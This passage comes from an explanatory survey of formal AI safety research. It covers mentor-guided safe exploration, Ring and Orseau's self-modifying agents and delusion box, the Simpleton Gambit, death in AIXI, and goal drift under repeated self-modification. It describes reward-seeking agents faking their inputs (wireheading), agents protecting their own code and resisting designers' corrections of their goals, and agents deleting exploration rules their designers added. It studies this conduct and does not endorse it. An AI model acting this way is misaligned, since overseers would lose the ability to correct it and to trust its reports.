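4. If it defers, the mentor chooses the action, and Mentee updates its beliefs about both the world and the mentor.
5. If it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs, and updates only its beliefs about the world.

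With a fixed discount factor, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero because Mentee, like BayesExp and Inq, has only a finite amount to learn. It follows that Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Once Mentee can learn nothing more by watching the mentor, it can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy, so it would notice if its own policy were doing worse.

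Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave any agent that entered it a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. An agent that stepped onto five unexplored squares at random would avoid the traps only about 33% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

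Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor itself. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Its probability of deferring fell slowly, and after the mentor led it away from a dispenser, it was slow to return.

The experiment shows that a mentor who is safe but otherwise useless can be enough, because Mentee supplied the goal-directed behaviour that its mentor lacked. It doesn't show how to find a safe mentor, since the researchers gave this one a map of the traps. Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it pursues reward, it may generalise badly from what it has seen and walk into a trap that the mentor would have avoided. The pessimistic agent is partly protected against this because it is cautious in every action.

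In both designs, the mentor acts instead of merely approving the agent's plans. The reason Cohen and colleagues give is that a person may never stumble into a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to ask for help only when a situation is unlike any the agent knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must choose an action in each of a series of situations. Every choice has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances. The agent never sees them and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do.

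They assume "local generalisation", which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, they first prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many narrow sections. Each section has its own safe action, which can't be inferred from the others. An agent that rarely asks for help must guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but the agent makes so many that its overall chance of avoiding disaster, the product of its chances at each step, falls to zero.

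The prospects are much better if the mentor's policy follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the pattern from occasional questions, follows it in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The agent rarely makes mistakes because it has learned the pattern, and each mistake is small because it asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar. As its planned lifetime grows, the rate at which it asks and the total extra risk it runs compared with its mentor both approach zero.

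The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a world with traps, endless new situations and no restarts. Plaut and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while becoming self-sufficient, and suggest that this may be the first formal proof of its kind. The agent doesn't need to know in advance what is dangerous, but it must recognise unfamiliar situations. In their example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carries about the same risk as a 3 mm one, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two as dissimilar.

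The agent can also take a very long time to become self-sufficient. In the proof about avoiding catastrophe, the upper limit on the number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, this limit falls to 10% of all steps after a million steps if n is 2, but only after 10^22 steps if n is 10. The agent may ask much less often than the limit allows, but the guarantee is clearly weaker in a complicated world.

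### What safety costs

In the example with the experiments, capping the total risk of ruin at 1% cuts the agent's expected income from about 4.1 times its starting level to 1.1, because it has to stop after 10 experiments instead of 900. If a mentor could point out the dangerous experiments, reducing the risk per experiment from 0.1% to 0.01%, the same cap would allow 100 experiments and an expected income of about 2. This improvement depends on the mentor already knowing where the dangers are.

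The quality of the guarantee depends on the mentor. If a mentor is sure to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent can match the mentor and still cause one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

A mentor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent in a world with a finite number of states can eventually earn the best possible reward, even if its mentor doesn't. The mentor must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. This would let an agent surpass a timid or erratic mentor, but not discover a good action that the mentor would never take.

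An agent more competent than any available mentor will often face choices of that kind. It could take only actions that it can probably undo, or try actions in simulation first. Cohen and colleagues list both among existing approaches to safe exploration. But the agent needs a good model of the world to know what it can undo or to build an accurate simulation, and it may have to explore to get that model.

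Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, and hope that by adulthood she can tell which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. They can do this because they know most of the dangers she will meet. An agent working with materials nobody has made before would have to judge the dangers using what it learned under supervision, and it couldn't safely test whether that judgement still held.

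## What do curious, cautious and reward-seeking agents do when they can rewrite themselves?

In 2011, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring published two companion papers that drop the usual assumption that a universal agent's inputs and code are safe from tampering. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the agent can rewrite its own code, which its environment can read but not change. In the other paper, Ring and Orseau first let the agent alter its own inputs, then let the environment alter the agent.

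### One equation, five goals

Ring and Orseau compare agents that plan in the same way and differ only in what they want. They adapted the planning rule from AIXI:

v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao), summed over every possible observation o

v(h) = w(t, k) × u(h) + the highest v(ha) that any action a offers

- h is a history of actions and observations, either real or imagined. Adding an action gives ha, and adding the observation that follows gives hao.
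- ρ (rho) is the agent's prior. Here it gives the probability of the next observation.
- u(h) is the utility function, which scores the history.
- w(t, k) is the horizon function. It says how much an agent at step t cares about step k, the last step of the history h.
- v is the total value the agent expects.

The agent imagines each action it could take, each observation that might follow, the best action after that, and so on. It then takes the action with the highest total value. The five goals are:

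| Agent | Score at each step, u(h) | Steps that count, w |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when it achieves its goal, which can happen only once, otherwise 0 | Every step, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |
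| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), the probability of its whole history with a minus sign | Only the step m steps ahead |
| Survival | 1 if its code is the same as at the start, otherwise 0 | The next m steps, equally |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent, and the knowledge-seeker is the curious one. The survival agent is prudent only in a narrow sense, since it protects only its own code. In this model, every possible environment is a deterministic program, and ρ(h) is the combined weight of the programs that could have produced the agent's history. If an observation rules out half of the remaining weight, ρ(h) might fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the knowledge-seeker's score would rise from −0.5 to −0.25.

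### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. With the box, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a program that the box applies to the next observation. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. For the research agent that designs battery materials, the box might be a way to make the battery tester show a perfect reading whatever the agent has built.

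The reward-seeking agent can use the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out how confident it must be that the box exists before it does so. Let P be that confidence, and let r̄ be the average reward per step that it expects if it leaves an existing box alone:

1. If the agent programs the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per step. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at least 0. The plan is therefore worth at least P.
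2. If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it gets r̄. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at most 1. This plan is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P).
3. Programming the box is therefore better once P > P × r̄ + 1 − P, which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or 2/3. If r̄ is 0.9, it is about 0.91. These are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst case for the box and the best case for the alternative. Suppose the agent would also earn 0.5 per step in a world without a box. If it would lose all its reward by failing to use the box, it would try once P passed 1/2. If it would lose nothing, it would try as soon as P was above zero.

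The goal-seeking agent judges success by its observations, so it can use the box to produce the ones it needs. Suppose it needs three observations to satisfy its goal, but actually achieving the goal would take ten steps. Each step of delay halves the goal's value, so the real work is worth 2^(−10) and the box is worth at least P × 2^(−3). The agent will use the box if P exceeds 2^(−7), or about 0.8%. If the real work took 20 steps, the threshold would be about 0.0008%, so a harder goal makes cheating more attractive.

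The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can learn that a box exists long before it understands the rest of the world. The number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes is roughly −log₂ of the weight it gave to the truth. If all the environments with a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/16, and the agent's actual environment has a weight of 2^(−1000), the agent will make about 4 mistakes in learning that there is a box and about 1,000 in learning everything else. Once it knows about the box, it will use it to show itself something perfectly predictable, such as a blank screen.

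The reward-seeker has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still see what is happening around it, but the other two agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare this to drug use, which can also damage a person's ability to reason and take in information.

Wireheading occurs when an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining the agent's goal in terms of its model of the world, instead of its inputs, as the natural way to prevent this. The method requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

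Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, also prefers giving an agent a goal that refers to the world rather than rewards. An agent rewarded whenever a person pushes a button might deceive or threaten that person. But she notes that designers would have to specify the goal in advance, which is harder than handing out rewards. A commenter adds that the agent would still have only its sensory data to tell real success from apparent success.

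### Why knowledge is harder to fake

Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the delusion box. This idealised agent knows what each action will lead to, but it still scores the results by how improbable they are under the original prior. If it always used the box to show itself observations it had chosen, its history would fit every environment that contains a box. With the weights in the last example, ρ(h) could then never fall below 1/16, whereas the agent could bring it down towards 2^(−1000) by observing the outside world.

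The argument doesn't rule out occasional use of the box. It applies to an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly.

Orseau gives a simpler explanation in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). An agent can't put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He suspects that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake. He adds that an agent wanting to predict every possible future might jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did. A knowledge-seeking agent places no value on such a trap.

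Noise is an exception for this early agent, which doesn't yet seek information gain. Orseau concedes in the interview that it would be fair to call the agent's endless watching of noise self-delusion.

A real agent would also have ways to cheat that the idealised one lacks. The idealised agent already knows what the box will show because it has unlimited computing power. A limited agent could have the box display the result of a long calculation that the agent hasn't done, and the result would surprise it without telling it anything about the world. It could also erase its memories and learn the same things again. The idealised agent gains nothing by forgetting, because u(h) depends on its complete history. Orseau says that he and Ring studied environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and that agents generally have difficulty noticing such changes.

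### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring introduced the Simpleton Gambit, a thought experiment about whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. Someone offers an agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a program that always takes the same default action. An agent that accepts gives up its general intelligence in a single step.

According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility would accept the offer, because no other choice would give it as much utility. If the offer were false, the agent would get very little and could do nothing about it. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 per step if it refuses, 1 if it accepts a genuine offer and 0 if it accepts a false one. If it chooses the option with the higher expected utility, it will accept once it is more than 60% sure that the offer is genuine.

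The agents' goals determine what a tempting offer would have to contain:

- **Reward-seeking:** a stream of reward higher than the agent could earn by acting for itself.
- **Goal-seeking:** a guarantee that the goal will come about sooner than the agent could manage. Since it can achieve the goal only once, it has no use for its abilities afterwards.
- **Prediction-seeking:** a world so regular that its predictions would always be right.
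- **Knowledge-seeking:** more new information than the agent could find by exploring. Few offers could meet this condition, and nobody could fake the information.
- **Survival:** nothing would work, because the agent scores 0 at every step after its code changes.

The knowledge-seeker's goal therefore protects its intelligence less than it seems to. Its utility function scores what it has observed, not its ability to learn from those observations or use them. If someone could show it everything it might have discovered, it would have no reason to stay able to choose its actions.

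An agent's decision also depends on which goals it uses to judge the outcome. In Heinisch's version of the gambit, the simpleton gets a new utility function that rates everything as perfect. Suppose the agent has ten steps left. By its present goals, refusing is worth 6 and accepting is worth 1. By the simpleton's goals, accepting is worth 10. The agent accepts if it judges each future step by the goals it will have at that step, or if it judges everything by the goals it will have at the end. Heinisch compares agents that accept to people who prefer bliss to keeping their power over the future.

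A commenter on Heinisch's post describes an agent that foresees that its future self will act on different goals, but judges the results by its present ones. It refuses the change because, by its present goals, accepting is worth 1 and refusing is worth 6. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for an agent that evaluates the future this way. But this agent, too, would agree to become a simpleton if doing so really would bring about more of what it wants now.

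### When the environment can rewrite the agent

Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the environment, which can change it. Each action now includes the program that the agent wants to run next, and each observation includes the program that will actually run. An agent can no longer plan as if it will always choose the best action later, so it has to work out what its future program will do:

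v(h, a) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × [w × u(hao) + v(hao, c(hao))]

Here c is the program that arrives with observation o, and c(hao) is the action this program will choose. The agent still scores the result with its original utility function, u.

The survival agent benefits from exploring if it expects to do so safely, because knowing more about its environment helps it avoid danger. But in some environments it stops exploring. In Ring and Orseau's example, action 1 leaves the agent alone, while action 0 deletes its program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the agent never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, or starts to reveal other threats, the agent won't find out. AIXI gives up on its detour for a similar reason.

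The reward-seeking agent comes to behave like the survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this from a case where only two programs are possible, the original agent and a simpleton that makes the box deliver a reward of 0:

1. The original agent can set the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step.
2. If something turns it into the simpleton, it gets 0.
3. It therefore gets the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, which is also exactly when the survival agent scores 1.
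4. The two agents have the same horizon, so their optimal versions behave identically.

Such an agent has a reason to keep the abilities it needs to protect its code and its box, but not the ones it used to earn reward.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must blind themselves to use the box, but they may need to see to stay safe. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box. It might also pursue its goal in the outside world, unless that seemed too dangerous. The prediction-seeker makes prediction errors when it looks for threats, and the search itself may be dangerous.

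The knowledge-seeker also tries to protect its code, since it needs its intelligence to choose informative actions. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it somewhat more timid, but it doesn't turn into a survival agent. To show why, they consider a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation surprises it. This agent has to stay intact to be surprised, but staying intact doesn't guarantee surprises, so it has to keep looking for them.

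Ring and Orseau present most of these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems with proofs. The agents are uncomputable, and the model requires an infinitely fast machine outside the world to run their code. The argument that the reward-seeker behaves like the survival agent covers only a special case and an agent that already knows its environment. A real agent with more possible programs to choose from might prefer a different one to its current code, if the new program kept the reward at 1.

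### Does a universal agent try to stay alive?

The survival agent protects itself because its designers made survival its goal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked how AIXI and similar agents would behave without that goal. They defined death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

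AIXI's hypotheses include programs that may stop producing output. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying:

chance of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | ha), summed over every possible observation e

Here ν is the agent's model of its environment. If the model gives one observation a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and all others 0, the agent's estimated chance of death is the remaining 0.1.

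Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind treats death as if it meant a reward of 0 forever. Whether it avoids death therefore depends on the reward scale its designers choose. If staying alive brings an average reward of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, death is worse and the agent avoids it. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.7 and death still brings 0, so the agent prefers to die. In standard models, the same subtraction doesn't change the agent's preference, because it also lowers the value of being dead. The proofs cover an agent that knows its environment and faces an action that is certain to kill it.

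Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safety mechanism. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be difficult.

An agent that does want to live can become overconfident by surviving. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that a certain act is dangerous, with a 10% risk of killing it each time, and a 10% chance that the act is safe. Each time it survives the act, the odds it gives to the act being dangerous fall by a tenth. After surviving 21 times, it considers the act slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. After 50, it thinks there is only about a 4% chance that the act is dangerous.

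The agent has reasoned correctly from its prior. If nine out of ten such agents started in dangerous worlds, about half of those still alive after 21 acts would be in safe ones. But an agent in a dangerous world grows more and more confident that its world is safe, and only its death could show that it was wrong. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends towards zero along its actual history, even if the true risk doesn't.

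The agent can keep fearing actions it never tries. If one action keeps it safe and another takes it off a cliff, it always chooses the safe one and gets no evidence that the cliff is harmless. So it may come to expect that it will live forever without concluding that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues caution that practical agents may behave differently.

### Curiosity, caution or both?

In these models, caution alone does little to keep an agent generally intelligent. The survival agent preserves a program that can learn almost anything, but it only has reason to learn what might help it keep that program unchanged.

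Curiosity alone does better, because the knowledge-seeker must stay intact to keep learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. However, it will accept more danger when safe exploration would teach it less. Suppose a safe plan would rule out 75% of the remaining weight within the agent's horizon, while a dangerous one would either kill it before it learned anything or rule out almost all of that weight. Since the agent cares only about how much weight is left, it will choose the dangerous plan if the chance of death is below 25%. If the safe plan ruled out 99.9%, it would accept a risk of no more than 0.1%.

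None of the five agents values both knowledge and survival for their own sake. Suppose a designer gives an agent one point for each of the next 1,000 steps that it survives, plus points for what it learns. An experiment with a 1% chance of killing it right away lowers its expected survival score by 10 points, so it will run the experiment only if it expects to earn more than 10 points from what it learns. This restrains its curiosity at first, but as it runs out of things to learn, fewer experiments are worth the risk, and it comes to resemble the survival agent.

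The designer could delay this by giving more points for knowledge, but the agent would then run more dangerous experiments early on. The agent's estimate of the danger matters just as much. If it had survived the experiment often enough to estimate the risk at 0.1% when it was really 1%, it would go ahead for anything worth more than 1 point.

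## Would the two motives survive repeated self-modification?

The Simpleton Gambit would end an agent's general intelligence in a single rewrite, but a gradual loss is harder to notice. An agent that modifies itself every week will make more than 500 changes in ten years, and each version decides what the next one will be like.

Whether curiosity and prudence last depends largely on whether the agent holds them as ends or as means. Goal preservation protects them if they are ends, but if they are means, the agent will drop them once they no longer serve a final goal.

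Suppose the research agent that designs battery materials spends 15 hours of computing time a day on general learning, and estimates that this helps its main task as much as 12 hours of direct work. If it values learning only as a means to that task, it will switch the 15 hours to direct work. If it also values learning for its own sake as much as 3 hours of direct work, the two options are equally good. If it values learning for its own sake as much as 5 hours, it will keep learning. It will also reject a rewrite that removes this value, because the rewritten agent would switch to direct work, which the present agent considers worse by the equivalent of 2 hours of direct work a day.

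When the two motives are only means to another goal, prudence is more likely to survive than curiosity, because an agent with almost any unfinished goal needs to avoid destruction. But such prudence protects only what the goal requires, so the research agent would guard its laboratory and still delete its knowledge of protein chemistry.

If the motives are final goals, the agent will also protect any mistake in how its designers defined them. An agent that values prediction error for its own sake may spend its life watching a noisy television. If its designers offer to make it value information gain instead, it has a reason to refuse, because the repaired agent would seek out less prediction error. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI will fix whatever it currently regards as a flaw. It might therefore replace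 an inefficient curiosity drive with a calculation but keep a badly defined final goal.

### Three ways to judge a changed future

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument for goal preservation into mathematics. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or goals it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

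- **The hedonistic agent** judges each future step by the goals it will have at that step.
- **The ignorant agent** judges the future by its present goals, but predicts that it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to its program.
- **The realistic agent** judges the future by its present goals and correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that changes its utility function to one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by playing well and would earn 0.1, by its original standard, if it no longer cared about winning. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a steady income of 1 is worth 10, so the agents would value the future from the next step on as follows:

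| Agent | Keeping its goals | Submitting the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Submits the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goals |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by adopting goals that everything satisfies. It may then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do serious damage by accident. Finally, they prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original goals.

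"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent does no worse by its original goals. An agent that cares only about batteries could become useless at everything else, and its self-modification would still count as harmless.

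The result is encouraging for curiosity as an end, because Everitt and colleagues list the knowledge-seeking agent among those their model can describe. A realistic version of that agent would keep seeking knowledge equally well after any number of rewrites. Prudence fits less easily, because the model requires an agent's score to depend on what it does and observes in the world, not on how it has changed itself. A final goal of avoiding explosions meets this requirement, but a final goal of keeping one's general learning method does not.

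Designers could drop the requirement and penalise every self-modification, but this would also discourage useful changes, such as those that make the agent faster.

Nothing protects an agent's habits from self-modification. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring, because exploration rules such as Thompson sampling usually lower the reward it expects. In the earlier example with two levers, the agent valued trying the unknown lever at 0.495 and never trying it at 0.5. If its designers had added a rule that made it try the lever anyway, the agent would have had a reason to delete that rule.

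A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally studies goals that lead an agent to accept such corrections. It calls a goal "recursively corrigible" if it also gives the agent a reason to build only successors that accept them. Such a goal could let designers repair a flawed definition of curiosity and still be able to repair the next version. But it would also let them remove curiosity altogether, so the motive would last only as long as they wanted it to.

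### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. On their account, an agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to pursue a goal it has at the time, so failing to pursue a goal it has already abandoned does not count.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper tests this with a version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that she acts irrationally if she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. She can seem never to act irrationally because on the second day she neither wants to paint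 the wall nor paints it.

The critic is right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue whatever it comes to want later. But an agent could care about a blue wall only while it has that goal. Everitt and colleagues' model includes both kinds of agent, and each maximises its own measure of value. So skill at choosing the means to a goal doesn't determine which kind an agent will be.

Another participant argued that the first kind is likely, because humans and present AI systems seem to care about things this way and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. One of the paper's authors found this plausible but pointed out that it assumes more than the original argument, which was meant to apply even to a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

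### How small mistakes can grow

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the realistic agent never chooses a worse action than it could. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped this assumption. They studied an agent whose choices can fall short of the best possible value by a small amount, ε (epsilon). If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss from step t onwards is at most:

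min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent could gain or lose. The first term grows because the agent discounts the future:

1. Seen from the first step, a loss of δ (delta) at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ.
2. The agent may accept any plan whose loss, seen from the first step, is no more than ε.
3. It may therefore accept a plan in which δ is as large as ε / γ^(t−1).

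Suppose γ is 0.99, so the most the agent could lose is 100, and ε is 0.01. The limit on its loss then rises as follows:

| Steps after the first | Largest expected loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.03% |
| 500 | 1.5% |
| 800 | 31% |
| About 916 | 100% |

If γ were 0.9 and the initial error were again 0.01% of the maximum, the agent could lose everything after about 87 steps. An equally imperfect agent that couldn't modify itself would never fall short by more than ε. For example, because the research agent gives almost no weight to anything two years away, it might adopt a successor that works well until then and then stops learning.

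These limits apply to averages over everything that might happen, so the agent can lose much more in unlikely situations. With an error of 0.01%, it could lose all its competence in a situation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising. An agent can therefore lose the skills it rarely needs long before its average performance suffers, and those skills distinguish a general intelligence from a specialist.

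Tětek and colleagues find a milder effect if an agent chooses perfectly but has slightly inaccurate goals, beliefs or discounting. Such an agent accepts only rewrites that are optimal by its own beliefs and values, so its losses don't grow over time. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of a possible 100, however often it modifies itself.

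A constant limit can still be high. The limit is about 18 out of 100 if the agent's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1 percentage points, and nearly 100 if they are wrong by up to 1 percentage point.

A slightly wrong definition of curiosity would therefore do limited damage, but slightly bad decisions about self-modification could eventually destroy even curiosity that was perfectly defined. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case that not every such agent will reach. They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human can correct it.

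### Copying a motive a hundred times

A simple illustration, separate from Tětek and colleagues' theory, shows how reliable each rewrite needs to be. Suppose each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of leaving curiosity intact. The chance that it is still intact after 100 rewrites is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per rewrite, that chance rises to about 90%. To raise it to 99%, designers would need 99.99% per rewrite.

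Real rewrites wouldn't be independent. The agent might get better at checking its work, or it might use the same faulty test every time.

A prudent agent would compare each new version of itself with an earlier one, but comparing it only with the previous version could miss gradual drift. If each version differs from the last by 1% and the agent rejects only changes of more than 2%, it would accept every rewrite, although the hundredth version might have little in common with the first. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that improve themselves repeatedly, therefore measures drift from the initial model. But the agent may also be able to edit the test. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) points out that a system that can change its evaluators and its model of itself can change the standard for judging whether a later version is still the same system.

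There is some experimental evidence about a very limited kind of repeated self-modification. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six large language models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In separate runs, Stroganov gave every model no goal, the goal of making itself happier, or the goal of making itself better in whatever sense it chose.

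Across 54 runs, all six models tended to write honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts. These values persisted even in a run that Stroganov extended to 101 rounds, although their wording changed. Both Claude models always decided to stop, but GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

The experiment measured the content of the prompts, not whether the models showed curiosity in their behavior. The underlying model also stayed the same throughout. If its training had made it likely to write about curiosity, it could put curiosity back into the prompt each time. An agent that had rewritten its own training or network might not do this. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 review of self-improving systems, leaves open whether safeguards persist when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement over many successive updates.

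Self-modification may leave a motive intact but remove the agent's ability to act on it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict between performance and learning in agents that modify themselves. Such an agent can change which hypotheses it can represent, how it updates them, and which further changes it will accept. A change that improves its results now may leave it unable to generalise from later corrections, even if it values learning as much as before.

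### Can learning undermine a goal?

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) argues that goal preservation conflicts with another tendency theorists expect in intelligent agents, which is to build better models of the world. With a better model, an agent may discover that an old goal was misguided or meaningless. He imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. The same could happen to a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

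This makes curiosity a possible threat to the agent's other goals, perhaps including prudence. If the goal about souls gives every outcome the same score, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, and no reason to stay intelligent. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't help here, because every rewrite is equally good under such a goal.

Tegmark thinks that only goals defined in physical terms are guaranteed to stay well defined as an agent becomes more intelligent. He lists the ability to predict the future and a measure of future opportunities among the goals that can probably be defined this way. The first resembles curiosity, and the second the kind of prudence that keeps options open. A carefully defined version of either might therefore outlast a goal about souls, which isn't defined in physical terms. Tegmark adds that such goals may not be desirable, since an agent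 could pursue them without leaving any room for people.

Self-modification poses a further problem for prudence, which protects the agent's own future. If an agent can copy itself, merge with other programs or replace most of its parts, it may be unclear which later systems count as its future self. The agent might discover that its "future self", like the soul, is poorly defined.

Tegmark also suggests that an agent that understands itself well might find ways round the goals its designers gave it. He compares this to contraception. People evolved a desire for sex because it led to reproduction, and contraception now lets them satisfy that desire without reproducing.

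But people who use contraception aren't abandoning a goal, because they never valued spreading their genes for its own sake. They valued only the things that used to lead to it. So the comparison is a better warning that designers may install the wrong goal than that an agent will drop the one it has. If designers make an agent value learning in the hope that this will keep it generally intelligent, the agent may go on valuing learning and care nothing for general intelligence.

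### When changing a goal serves it

An agent can also have a good reason, by its present goals, to change those goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström list three conditions that they expect to hold in most such cases:

1. The agent expects to do better by its old goals if it changes them.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
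3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

Suppose the agent promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, the agent would gain nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the agent visibly changed its goals so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and both would be better off.

The same reasoning applies to bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that has modified itself to suffer terribly from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have modified themselves this way, they will get nothing.

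These cases don't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because its model assumes that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. In these cases they do, because people and other agents respond to the modification.

An agent that modifies itself could lose its prudence early. An agent that dreads irreversible loss is easy to blackmail, because anyone who can threaten it with such a loss can make demands. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might protect itself by making itself hate giving in to blackmailers. A prudent agent could therefore choose to become less prudent for its own protection.

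A series of such changes can turn an agent against its original goal, even if each change is sensible at the time. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants only paperclips and forms an alliance with one that wants only thumbtacks. To build trust, each changes its goals to value both equally. They then meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Because they now value both equally, they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree and come to hate paperclips.

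It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was bad by its original goals. An agent that valued curiosity could protect it in the same way. But the more an agent's old goals restrict what it can become, the less other agents gain from its promise to change.

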